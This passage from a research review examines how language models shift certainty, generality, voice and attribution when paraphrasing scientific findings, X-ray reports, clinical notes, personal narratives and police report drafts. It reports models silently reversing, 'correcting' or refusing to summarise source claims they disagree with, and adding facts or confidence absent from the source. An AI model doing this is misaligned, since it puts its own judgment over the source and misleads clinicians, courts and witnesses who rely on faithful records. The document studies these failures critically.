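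Nobody can measure c directly. Belem and colleagues first tried existing programs that score each text on its own, but these barely distinguish between texts that already sound confident. One program scored a sentence in which findings "suggested" something at 0.997, and a version in which they "strongly support" it at 0.999. The researchers therefore estimated δ by having GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts side by side.

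The judge receives the source and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B", without being told which is the original. It gives its reasoning, then picks one of five answers, from "Clearly A" through "No Clear Difference" to "Clearly B". LLM judges can favour a text because of its position, so the researchers ran every comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the judge favoured the same text both times but to different degrees, the researchers kept the weaker verdict. If the two verdicts contradicted each other, as happened with 7% to 18% of the science pairs depending on the model and task, the researchers counted a tie.

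To validate the judge, the researchers had 129 people compare 240 pairs of scientific findings on the same scale. The participants often disagreed, with an agreement (α) of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Each person's answers had an average correlation of 0.34 with the consensus of the others, compared with 0.47 for the judge's answers. The judge is therefore a better guide than one typical reader to how readers in general will take a sentence. Low agreement is a general problem in measuring changes of meaning, and here it means that there is often no clear right answer to compare the judge against. The participants did not compare radiology sentences, so the judge's verdicts on those have less support.

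An earlier test shows how often the judge reports a change that isn't there. The researchers made small edits to scientific findings so that each new version was more certain, less certain or equally certain, with 100 pairs of each kind. The judge correctly identified 99 of the less certain versions and 91 of the more certain ones, but it also reported a change in 13 of the pairs meant to be equal. Some of those pairs may really have differed a little, but a measured distortion rate of 12% or 13% could be mostly judge error.

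### Results for single sentences

The main experiment used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from a Boston hospital's chest X-ray reports. The researchers chose half of the X-ray sentences for their uncertain wording. Five models paraphrased each sentence. They also rewrote the scientific findings as a New York Times journalist might and put the X-ray sentences into simpler language.

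| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Upward changes per downward change (science; X-ray) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9; 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5; 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7; 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0; 1.9 |
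| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0; 0.6 |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano raised and lowered certainty about equally often on science, but raised it three times as often as it lowered it on X-ray sentences. Llama was balanced on science but lowered certainty more often than it raised it on X-ray sentences.

Some paraphrases clearly make a claim more certain. Researchers wrote that the happiness of having a child "may be" strongest the first time, and Gemini changed this to "is". They wrote that peer influence "appears to be" a significant factor in prescribing antibiotics, and Claude described doctors' decisions as "heavily influenced" by colleagues. Paraphrases can also clearly make a claim less certain, as when one replaced "is therefore shown to be more effective" with "The results suggest".

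Paraphrasing can be expected to make some tentative sentences more certain and some certain ones more tentative, because sentences at either extreme have little room to move further in the same direction. But in the science tasks, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain quarter of sentences, while the models lowered it in only 20% to 50% of the most certain quarter. Claude and Gemini also made about a fifth of the most certain sentences sound even more certain.

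### How large the changes are

Most of these changes are small. If only the judge's "clearly" verdicts count, the distortion rate for news rewriting falls from 44–75% to 4–16%, though four of the five models still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. The headline figures are therefore not the share of sentences whose meaning a model reversed. In a police record, however, even a small change can matter if the disputed point is how sure the witness was.

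Some of the judge's verdicts are also questionable. A radiologist wrote that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude". The rewrite was "It is difficult to determine whether or not there is fluid", which the judge scored as clearly more certain. The rewrite is more direct about the difficulty, but it leaves open whether there is any fluid, so a doctor would learn about as much from either version.

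The wording of the instructions may partly explain why the rates were higher in science than in medicine. For the scientific paraphrases, Belem and colleagues told the models to avoid copying phrases from the source, which practically forces a model to replace "may" or "suggests" with something else. They left this out of the instruction for single X-ray sentences. For news, they asked for a sentence "suitable for publication" and did not mention keeping the meaning. When they asked models to simplify X-ray sentences, they told them to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations, and four of the five models had their lowest rates on this task.

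Human journalists also change the certainty of claims. Belem and colleagues ran the same judge on news sentences that people had written about the same scientific findings and found a distortion rate of 23.9%, well below any model's rate for news. The researchers treat this as a rough check of scale because the journalists had not worked from the same instructions or from a single sentence. The lower rate still suggests that the models were doing more than reproducing the average habits of science journalism.

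### Repeated rewriting and whole documents

A case file often contains rewrites of rewrites, such as the police summaries that Lynn and Canning examined. Belem and colleagues simulated this by having each model paraphrase its own output up to five times, then compared every version with the original.

With scientific findings, most of the change in certainty came in the first rewrite. With X-ray sentences, the change continued to build up over later rewrites, almost entirely toward greater certainty. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share with lowered certainty stayed roughly flat. The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedges per word as the scientific ones. The researchers suggest the change may have continued because more hedges were left to remove after the first rewrite.

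The rates were much lower when the models rewrote whole documents. In 500 academic abstracts, models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the findings that the judge could match between the original and the rewrite, and raised it at least three times as often as they lowered it. In the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports, they changed the certainty of only 2% to 5% of the matched sentences.

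The second result is encouraging, since a whole report is closer to what a doctor or an officer would give a model. But most sentences in an X-ray report state a finding plainly, such as a clear lung, whereas the single-sentence test deliberately included many uncertain ones. These sections average about six sentences, so a 5% rate per sentence would still affect about one report in four if the changes were independent. Belem and colleagues have not validated the judge against human readers for whole documents, and they call these results initial evidence.

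### Larger models

Belem and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with larger versions of three of the models. Each downward rate below is the total distortion rate minus the upward rate.

| Model | News: raised | News: lowered | X-ray paraphrase: raised | X-ray paraphrase: lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
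| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

When writing news, larger Claude models raised certainty less often than smaller ones. The largest GPT model changed certainty about as often as the smallest, but it lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it. So even within one task, language models don't always make claims sound surer. On X-ray sentences, GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest rate of all. GPT-5.4 mini was also the judge and might have scored its own style too highly, but one of the older scoring programs ranks the three GPT models in the same order.

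These figures don't cover models released since then. The comparison gives little reason to assume that a more capable model will preserve the certainty of a claim unless it has been tested for that.

### Broader claims in science summaries

A summary can also make a claim too broad while keeping every "may". Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the abstracts and articles they came from. They looked for three changes:

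- A result about particular patients becomes a statement about a whole group or treatment.
- The past tense becomes the present. One abstract reported that a procedure "was safe and could be performed successfully", and DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option".
- A description becomes a recommendation.

Overall, the models' summaries of abstracts had twice the odds of containing such a generalisation as the abstracts themselves. The worst were DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instruction. The researchers also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).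 These experts were writing for other experts, so the gap might have been smaller if a university press office had written the human summaries.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. The recommendation is well supported for Claude 2 but less so for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the simplest instruction, Claude 3.7's summaries of medical abstracts contained generalisations 20 percentage points more often than the abstracts did. The difference for ChatGPT-4.5 was nearly the same, at 21 points, but only ChatGPT-4.5's was statistically significant.

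Readers of a science summary sometimes need a general statement in the present tense, but changing the past tense to the present is riskier in testimony. In an invented example, a woman says "he shouted at me when I got home", and the summary changes this to "he shouts at her when she gets home", which turns one incident into a habit. A count of hedges would miss this change because no hedge was removed.

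### Possible explanations

Shortening is one cause, because a model that has to fit a finding into one short sentence may drop the hedges. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to raise certainty. But when they looked only at rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models still raised certainty in roughly half of the news sentences.

Models may also have learned the conventions of a genre, such as journalism. In the news task, Claude and Gemini often opened with phrases such as "Researchers have discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the source's "We find". This could explain the news results, but not the changes in ordinary paraphrases, which had no journalistic style to imitate.

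A model might also strengthen claims that agree with what it has learned and weaken those that don't. Belem and colleagues tested this by asking each model how strongly it supported or opposed the scientific findings. The answers barely correlated with the changes in certainty (about −0.1), so the models' own views don't seem to explain the ordinary changes.

What a model treats as true affects its summaries much more when the source is plainly false. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the main claim, which agreed with what models generally treat as true in one version and conflicted with it in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the claim faithfully in about 99% of summaries when it agreed, but only 67% when it conflicted. Across models, the failures included replacing "confirmed" with "claims",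 adding a correction, refusing to summarise, and reporting the opposite of the document's claim. The difference nearly disappeared for political, moral and unsettled scientific questions, where the models did not firmly favour either side.

The two results are compatible. Published findings seldom contradict what a model has learned, so Belem and colleagues may have had few strong disagreements to detect. A model's training also gives it no firm basis for judging whether a glass fell off a particular bar. But if a witness describes something that sounds medically or physically impossible, the model might write a more plausible version in the statement. This is a guess, because Zahraei and colleagues used only written documents.

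A fourth explanation is preference training, which follows a model's initial learning from text. The developer gives the model pairs of answers and trains it to produce the kind that raters preferred. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters may like confident, widely applicable answers and mark down careful ones. Belem and colleagues cite research on question answering in which a preference for language that sounds certain appeared after such training, but they point out that the research did not involve rewriting.

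Zahraei and colleagues have more direct evidence that preference training affects faithfulness. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an openly available model, the gap between the two kinds of document widened from 4 percentage points before preference training to 31 after it. On safety-related topics such as health misinformation, the share of summaries that silently reversed the claim rose from 6% to 47%. The results show that preference training can teach a model to override its source. However, the model failed by weakening, correcting or reversing claims, not by strengthening them, so the results don't explain why models turn "may" into "is".

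Models may also be imprecise with words for uncertainty. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, sets of predicted probabilities and had them choose one phrase for how likely an event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and another for how uncertain the prediction was. The models usually gave the same answer to the same question, but their choices did not reliably follow the order of the numbers, especially for uncertainty. Such imprecision could account for many small changes in both directions, but it would not by itself make upward changes more common.

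### Instructions to preserve certainty

To try to reduce distortion on the science tasks, Belem and colleagues told the model to preserve the meaning, then also not to hallucinate (invent content), and finally to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three instructions, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

With the third instruction, unlike the first two, increases and decreases in certainty roughly balanced out. But about 40% of the rewrites still differed from their source in certainty, so someone who checked only the average change would wrongly conclude that the problem was gone. In a set of witness statements, wrongly adding a hedge to one person's statement does not make up for removing one from another person's.

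A vaguer instruction can make models less faithful. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalised conclusion nearly doubled. DeepSeek's rate of overgeneralisation rose from 26% to 67%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11% to 4%. Zahraei and colleagues also tested an instruction to report the source faithfully, which helped most models but made five of the 15 less faithful. One of these, Gemma 3 12B, had often reported a false claim accurately and added a separate note disagreeing with it. The instruction banned any added opinion, and the model became much less faithful on the topics where it had used such notes. Instructions for drafting statements should therefore probably let the model flag doubts outside the statement itself.

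Studies disagree about the best temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer generalisations at 0, the least random setting, and recommend it. Belem and colleagues found that models distorted certainty more at 0, mostly by making claims sound more certain. The two studies used different models and tasks and measured different kinds of change, so both findings may be right, but neither is a good basis for choosing a temperature for police interviews.

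Checking each rewrite against its source seems more promising than improving the instruction. Belem and colleagues suggest having software compare the two and reject any rewrite that changes the certainty, but they have not tested this. Retraining is another option. When Zahraei and colleagues reversed the training pairs so that the model learned to prefer faithful summaries of claims it would otherwise dispute, the gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

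### Uncertainty in AI-written clinical notes

Medicine has the most evidence on language models that turn speech into a record. AI scribes record a consultation and draft the doctor's note, which the doctor then edits and signs. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final notes for 62,811 note sections from real outpatient visits in California. The researchers used a list of 536 terms to find hedges in the passages that clinicians had reworded.

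In 4,803 sections, clinicians' edits added hedges to reworded passages that had none, and in 3,135 they removed all the hedges. The extra hedges may largely reflect extra text, because the passages were longer after editing and the averages that Zhou and colleagues report work out at about three hedges per 100 words both before and after. The individual substitutions are better evidence of whether clinicians were restoring doubt that the software had removed. Clinicians changed "likely" to "possibly" 71 times, more than any other substitution, and the reverse is not among the ten most common.

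Zhou and colleagues did not compare the drafts with recordings, so they can't show whether a doctor who adds "possibly" is restoring a word spoken in the room or recording a doubt that nobody voiced. The doctor may also be adding it out of legal caution. Zhou and colleagues cite an interview study, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, in which clinicians said they "tend to hedge more in medicine" and described phrases such as "low suspicion" as legal protection. Many of these hedges concern the doctor's diagnosis rather than what the patient claimed.

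Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes and checked the 565 resulting notes against the transcripts. The consultations included British ones with actors as patients and some that the researchers had written, and none involved real patients.

Several of the errors turned a possibility or a plan into a fact:

| In the consultation | In the note |
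|---|---|
| The patient still has to arrange a heart tracing (ECG) with reception | The clinic did the tracing that day |
| The doctor offers a choice between two antibiotics | The doctor prescribed both |
| The recording of the patient's answer about allergies is inaudible | The patient is allergic to aspirin |
| The patient describes symptoms over the telephone | The doctor examined the patient and observed them |

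The last two are also errors of source attribution, because the notes contain an inaudible answer attributed to the patient and an observation the doctor never made. The aspirin error occurred in a consultation about chest pain, where it could have led a doctor to withhold a drug the patient needed. A list of hedging terms like the one Zhou and colleagues used would miss most of these errors, since a speaker can make it clear that a test has not happened yet without using a word like "maybe".

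Fox and colleagues found at least one serious error in 31% of the notes. They used language models to find and check the errors, and on a sample of the notes, the share with an error ranged from 28% to 97% depending on how strict the check was. Two clinicians reviewed small samples and upheld 32 of the 33 errors that the check had accepted. But they also judged all 13 rejected errors in their samples to be real, so they may have been inclined to agree with whatever they were shown. The examples are therefore more informative than the percentage.

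Clinicians do not always object when an AI scribe changes the wording. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* quotes a clinician who had asked "could you hear any voices" and found "denied auditory hallucinations" in the note. The clinician called this "a very good interpretation", and it is ordinary medical language. But auditory hallucinations also include music and other sounds, so the patient appears to have denied more than the clinician asked about. In medical notes, "denied" means only that the patient said no, but a juror might think the doctor doubted the answer.

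## How language models rewrite personal accounts and transcripts of speech

Belem and colleagues tested sentences that scientists and radiologists had written for other professionals. Other researchers have given language models material closer to testimony, including stories about people's own lives and transcripts of ordinary speech. None of it comes from witnesses or suspects, but much of it describes events in the first person.

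In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal narratives, which averaged 244 words. The narratives were a mix of written stories, such as Reddit posts, and transcripts of oral histories. Each model rewrote every narrative under three instructions: to improve it while preserving its meaning, to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and simply to rewrite it. This produced 2,700 rewrites.

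### Changes in style

Van Nuenen counted 13 markers of style before and after rewriting and expressed each change as Cohen's d:

d = (average after rewriting − average before) / standard deviation

By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These are some of the changes under the first instruction, averaged over the three models:

| Marker | Change | d |
|---|---|---|
| Function words, such as "the", "of" and "but" | −8.4% | −1.13 |
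| First-person pronouns | −8.6% | −0.57 |
| Contractions | −31.4% | −0.48 |
| Average word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
| Emotion words | +14.4% | +0.58 |
| Dashes | +325.7% | +1.12 |

Contractions changed by a far larger percentage than function words but have a smaller d, because d also depends on how much a marker varies. Van Nuenen calculated the standard deviation differently for pronouns, contractions and emotion words, so their d values are not strictly comparable with the others.

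All three models moved all 13 markers in the same direction, although GPT-5.4 changed the stories about half as much as the other two. Asking for a rewrite instead of an improvement made almost no difference.

Many of these changes don't alter what the speaker claimed. "I cannot stop crying" means the same as "I can't stop crying", even if it sounds calmer. Dropping a first-person pronoun can also be harmless, as when "I got up and I left" becomes "I got up and left". But if "I saw him leave" becomes "he left", the reader no longer knows that the speaker saw it. Counting pronouns can't distinguish the harmless omission from the one that loses information.

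In one spoken account, the chief financial officer of a health insurer said "We have to make projections" about healthcare costs, and Gemini wrote that the job "requires accurately forecasting" them. The officer also advised listeners to "try to go toward an area" with a broad perspective, and Gemini wrote "I always advise seeking out roles" of that kind. The rewrite added a claim about accuracy and made one piece of advice sound habitual. Van Nuenen chose the published examples because they had changed a lot, so they do not show how often such changes happen.

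It remains unclear whether models change speech more than they change informal writing. Twelve of the 13 markers changed in the same direction in oral histories, Reddit posts and written recollections. The main article reports the strongest effects in the oral histories, where contractions fell (d = −1.15), but its supplement describes the effects there as intermediate.

### Asking the model to preserve the speaker's voice

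Instructing the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of the changes by 32%, from a d of 1.11 to 0.76. The direction of the changes stayed the same in 85% of cases. Contractions were an exception, and became slightly more common in the rewrites by GPT and Claude. Changes to first-person pronouns and function words shrank by only 10 to 15%.

Van Nuenen suggests that users can control what a model adds better than what it removes. This is a problem for witness statements because speakers probably also find omissions harder to spot than additions.

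Telling a model to preserve the writer's voice did not always prevent additions either. One writer described scrolling through an online server and finding that a stranger had changed their name to "disgusting trash". Claude, given this instruction, added "one evening", which was not in the sentence it was rewriting, and changed "I became worried" to "Something inside me shifted". It apparently treated "voice" as a request for more expressive prose. An instruction to keep the speaker's own words and add no facts might work better, but van Nuenen did not test one.

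### Events, hindsight and reasons

Van Nuenen also measured how the narrators presented their experience:

| Marker | d, "improve" | d, preserve voice |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses with verbs of action or perception | −0.31 | −0.01 |
| "I" followed by an action verb, as in "I walked" | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| Phrases of hindsight, such as "looking back" | +0.49 | +0.33 |
| Causal links, such as "because" | −0.47 | −0.39 |
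| Abstract nouns, such as "realization" | +0.58 | +0.14 |

Van Nuenen describes the first three changes as a shift from embedded narration, in which the narrator tells events as they happened, to distanced narration, in which the narrator looks back and interprets them. For example, a model might rewrite a witness's "he was shouting and I backed off" as "looking back, I realise the situation was tense". This replaces something the witness saw and heard, which a lawyer can test by asking what the man shouted, with a later judgement. A lawyer could also use "looking back" to suggest that the witness had reconstructed the scene.

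Losing a causal link can matter just as much. "I hit him because he had a knife" gives a reason that could support a claim of self-defence. If a paraphrase changes this to "He had a knife. I hit him", the reader has to infer the reason.

The d of −0.47 is weaker evidence than it appears that models remove links such as "because". Van Nuenen counted these links per sentence, and Claude's rewrites had about nine more sentences than the originals, so Claude's rate would have fallen even if it had kept every "because". GPT and Gemini merged sentences, which raises their rates.

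Models can also add reasons. In another of van Nuenen's examples, a writer says a couple broke up "mutually over the phone agreeing that we have" a recurring issue. GPT-5.4 wrote that they broke up "because we both knew there was a recurring issue". This is a plausible inference, but the writer had only said what they agreed on during the call.

### What a similarity score can miss

To check whether the rewrites kept their meaning, van Nuenen used embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program calculates from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. If a and b are the lists for the original and the rewrite, their cosine similarity is:

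similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds up the results. The bottom adjusts for the overall size of each list, so two lists with the same proportions score 1. GPT-5.4's rewrites averaged 0.90, Claude's 0.85 and Gemini's 0.84, while random pairs of texts averaged 0.22. Van Nuenen concludes that the models mainly changed the form of the stories, not their content.

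The scores show that the rewrites were still about the same events, but not that they kept 84% or 90% of the claims. A 200-word account that loses one "I think", or changes "it fell" to "I dropped it", still has the same people, place and objects, so its score may barely change. The comparison with random texts is also a weak test, since even a badly distorted account of a burglary resembles the original more than it resembles a story about a break-up.

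Another group of researchers used the same embedding program, among others, and concluded that language models change what people mean. They used a harder comparison, between the models' revisions and the changes writers made to their own drafts. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because a rewrite can be far closer to its source than to an unrelated text and still differ from it more than the writer would have wanted.

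### Edits for grammar only

The second group used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from a 2021 collection. Three models revised the first drafts under several instructions, including one to revise for grammar. The models tended to move all the essays in the same direction, while the students' own revisions had moved them in various directions.

The researchers report that even grammar edits significantly altered the meaning, but changed the essays much less than other rewriting did. On one embedding measure, GPT-5 mini's grammar edits shifted the essays by 0.051. Its "minimal edits", for which the researchers asked it to rewrite the essays at a similar length, shifted them by 0.24 to 0.29. Minimal edits also removed 31 to 56% of the pronouns, whereas the students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any type of word by less than 5%.

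Even when the average shift is small, particular claims can change. One student wrote "I believe this would be an accommodation" for people with disabilities. GPT-5 mini, asked only to correct the grammar, removed "I believe". It also removed "perhaps" from a remark about drivers and alcohol, and added a closing sentence about risks and uncertainties. None of these changes corrected a grammatical error. Removing "I believe" and "perhaps" made the student sound surer, but the model also made another claim conditional, changing the student's statement that self-driving cars "would be electric" to "if self-driving cars are electric".

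A general revision of the same essay made a more serious change. The student described how a group of friends swerved on a "windy and slippery road" and hit a tree, then discussed how tiredness, distraction and alcohol affect drivers in general. In GPT-5 mini's version, "impaired driving judgment" and a lapse of attention had helped cause that crash. The student had not made this claim, which in a witness statement would be an accusation against the driver.

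These are written essays, and an editor may reasonably try to strengthen an argument. A request for a general revision also gives the model more freedom than an officer should give it when tidying a statement. The grammar edits are more relevant to police work because the request seems safe, and a busy officer might not compare the result with the original line by line.

The same researchers asked about 100 people in the United States to write about whether money leads to happiness, some of them with a language model available. Essays by people who relied heavily on the model were 69% more likely to stay neutral than essays by people without one. The heavy users felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people without a model were with theirs. People who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like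 those written without one.

Participants chose how much to use the model, so those with weaker opinions may have relied on it more. The neutral essays are therefore not clear evidence that the model changed anyone's mind or hid their view. The finding about satisfaction is more useful here, because if people can be content with a text that they do not think sounds like them, a witness's willingness to sign a draft is weak evidence that it keeps what they meant.

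### Tidying speech

Transcripts of speech give a model more to tidy than essays do, because speakers break off and correct themselves. *CandorMD* (2026) describes a system for training clinicians to tell patients about medical errors. Its developers used Claude to remove such disfluencies from transcripts while preserving the content. They published two randomly chosen examples, one of which is only the word "Right".

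In the other example, the speaker imagines explaining a mistake to a patient. The speaker begins "Somebody gave you", breaks off, and starts again with "let's say we gave you a medication that we knew you were allergic to". Claude wrote "somebody gave you the wrong medication", which restored the abandoned wording and lost the change to "we", by which the speaker had accepted responsibility. Claude kept some of that responsibility in "something we knew you were allergic to", but left out the apology that followed, including the words "and we shouldn't have".

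One example cannot show how often models do this, but it shows that the seemingly clerical task of removing false starts requires a judgment about which version the speaker meant.

Some speech recognition software now makes that decision while it transcribes. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a setting that removes fillers and repetitions and resolves self-corrections "in favor of the speaker's final intent". Applied correctly, that rule would have kept "we". On the developers' own five-point scale, the polished transcripts scored 3.44 for faithfulness, about the same as the 3.47 for raw transcripts tidied by a separate language model.

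The separate method at least produces a raw transcript to compare with the tidy one. To get one with the built-in method, someone would have to run the recording through the software again with the setting turned off.

### Conversational and formal hedges

Summaries change speech more than tidying does. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had a language model summarise transcripts of 74 long Japanese medical videos. They counted conversational hedges, such as the Japanese expressions for "maybe", "kind of" and "I feel that", and formal hedges, such as those for "probably", "in some cases" and "it is considered that".

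Conversational hedges fell by about four fifths, to roughly nine per thousand words. Formal hedges rose to about five per thousand, which made up for only a small part of the loss. In a separate count using a standard Japanese dictionary of word categories, words expressing doubt and words expressing certainty both became less frequent.

The summaries seem to have removed much of the language people use to weaken or insist on their own claims. A summary of a witness's account could drop "I'm absolutely positive" as well as "I think". If summarising simply made speakers sound more confident, words of certainty should have stayed as common or become more common, but they became less common.

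The increase in formal hedges could also affect whose doubt a record shows. "I feel that" attributes the doubt to the speaker, while "it is considered that" leaves out who holds it. Wake and colleagues did not trace individual claims, so they cannot tell whether the model replaced one with the other. Their counts also don't show whether the surviving claims became firmer, because a summary that omits a claim omits its hedge too. The paired comparisons that other researchers used to measure certainty distortion would be a better test of that. Some of the lost hedges may not have expressed any doubt, because the Japanese expression for "kind of" can be mere filler.

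The changes coincided with a large difference in how another language model judged the videos. Wake and colleagues asked it to separate 64 misleading videos from ten medically sound ones. It missed one misleading video when it read the full transcripts and 32 when it read the summaries. But it also wrongly rejected six sound videos when it read the transcripts and only two when it read the summaries, so the summaries made it more likely to accept videos of either kind. The summaries also contained more institutional and technical terms, which Wake and colleagues think may have made the misleading videos seem more authoritative.

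The summariser was a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2, a small model from 2024, and newer models may keep more of the speaker's wording. Copying sentences verbatim from the transcript caused no significant change in hedges, but in a check of eight videos, this method found only 192 of 845 relevant sentences.

### Comparison with police style

Some of these changes resemble what police officers do when they write. *The language of police reports* (Ćetković, 2017) examines 96 reports by British and Irish officers about their own work. *A Computational Forensic Linguistic Analysis of Narrative and Question-Answer Structures* (Werner, François and Bitzer, 2026) examines records of 50 real Italian interrogations of people who had cooperated with investigations into the Mafia. Police had turned the interview into a first-person monologue in half of these records and kept the questions and answers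 in the rest.

| Feature | Language models | Police writing | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Less common | Officers keep "I", and the Italian monologues use it heavily | Different |
| Repetition | Vocabulary becomes more varied | Officers repeat nouns, such as "this youth" | Different |
| Telling of events | More hindsight, fewer action verbs | Past tense and chronological order, often with "then" after the subject | Different |
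| Abstract nouns | More common | Common, as in "in attendance" for "there" | Similar |
| Formal vocabulary | Longer words, and more technical terms in the Japanese summaries | "Thereafter", "upon" and "prior to" | Similar tone, different words |
| Hedges | Fewer conversational ones, more formal ones in the Japanese summaries | Rock's officer dropped "I would say" and kept "about" | Possibly similar |
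| Passives that name who acted | Not counted | 526 in about 2,500 sentences | Unknown |

The difference in repetition probably reflects officers' aims. Ćetković thinks they repeat "this youth" instead of writing "he" to prevent confusion about whom they mean. A model that varies its vocabulary might call the same person "the youth", "the young man" and "the suspect", and a reader could wonder whether there was more than one person.

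The difference in first-person use calls for caution. Singular first-person verbs scored 26.3 in the Italian monologues and 21.9 in the question-and-answer records, but those records include the interviewers' speech, which would lower their score. The two sets also come from different interviews, so Werner and colleagues cannot show how police changed any one person's account. An officer writing a first-person statement has to use "I", whereas van Nuenen's models were free to rephrase, so a model told to draft a witness statement might well use "I" as often as an officer does.

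Where the styles match, the most likely reason is that officers and models both turn informal language into formal prose, which tends to have longer words and more abstract nouns whoever writes it. Officers also write for legal readers and copy the style of legal documents. Van Nuenen's experiment does not identify the source of the models' style. The resemblance is therefore not evidence that models learned their style from police reports, or that they would distort the same claims as an officer.

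Formal wording may sometimes help the speaker. The police trainees in Ask's experiment took an assault less seriously when the report had informal vocabulary and quotation marks that cast doubt on the victim. A model that made a victim's account more formal could lead readers to take the assault more seriously without changing any facts, but nobody has tested this with a model's rewrites.

The differences matter to anyone trying to work out who chose the words in a disputed statement. Van Nuenen tested whether a program could match each rewrite to its original among the 300 stories by style. It correctly matched 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, but only 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's. Guessing would match 0.3%. Little of the speaker's style may therefore be left in a rewritten statement. A linguist who looked only for police habits, such as the placing of "then" in Bentley's statement,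 might find none and wrongly conclude that the words were the witness's own.

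## Police reports drafted by AI from body-camera audio

Hundreds of police departments in the United States now use a language model to write the first draft of an officer's report. The best-known tool is Draft One, made by Axon, the largest supplier of police body cameras. It works from the camera's audio, so it paraphrases what witnesses and suspects said as well as the officer's account.

*AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a test that ABC News in Australia reported in October 2026. An officer used Draft One to draft a report on a past case, and the draft stated that a person with a hidden firearm had "previously made threats" against a woman's life. According to the officer, the woman said on the footage that there were "no threats or anything like that". In a live case, the error could have affected the charge. Fradella and White point out that nearly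 all American convictions come from guilty pleas, so the police report is often the fullest account the lawyers have.

Police outside the United States are also starting to use AI to draft reports. rdnewsnow's *Alberta, B.C. Mounties are using AI to write reports* (2026) describes a Canadian pilot that covers cases from traffic tickets to serious offences, but not murder.

### From the recording to the signed report

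Police Magazine reported at the launch that the camera uploads its audio over the mobile network and the software transcribes it, so that a draft can be ready within five minutes of an incident ending. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) explains that the officer then enters a few details, which the software sends to a language model with the transcript and Axon's instructions. In 2024 the model was OpenAI's GPT-4.

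| Step | What happens | Whose words are affected |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | The camera records everyone in range, and any television or radio | Quiet or distant speakers may be lost |
| Transcript | Speech recognition turns the audio into text | Everyone's |
| Details | The officer enters the type of crime, its severity and whether there was an arrest | Nobody's, but the model now has a legal label for the event |
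| Draft | The model writes a first-person report for the officer | Witnesses and suspects become reported speech, and the officer becomes the narrator |
| Placeholders | The officer fills gaps that the software has left for missing information | The officer adds to the account |
| Approval | The officer edits the draft, acknowledges the use of AI and swears that the report is accurate | The officer can change anyone's |

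No one asks the witness or the suspect to check the text at any of these steps. If an officer wearing a camera had asked the customer in the bar whether the glass hit the man, and the customer had answered "Um, yeah, I think so," a draft might read "The witness confirmed that the glass struck him." This invented sentence drops the hedge, and "confirmed" makes an uncertain answer to a question sound like independent support.

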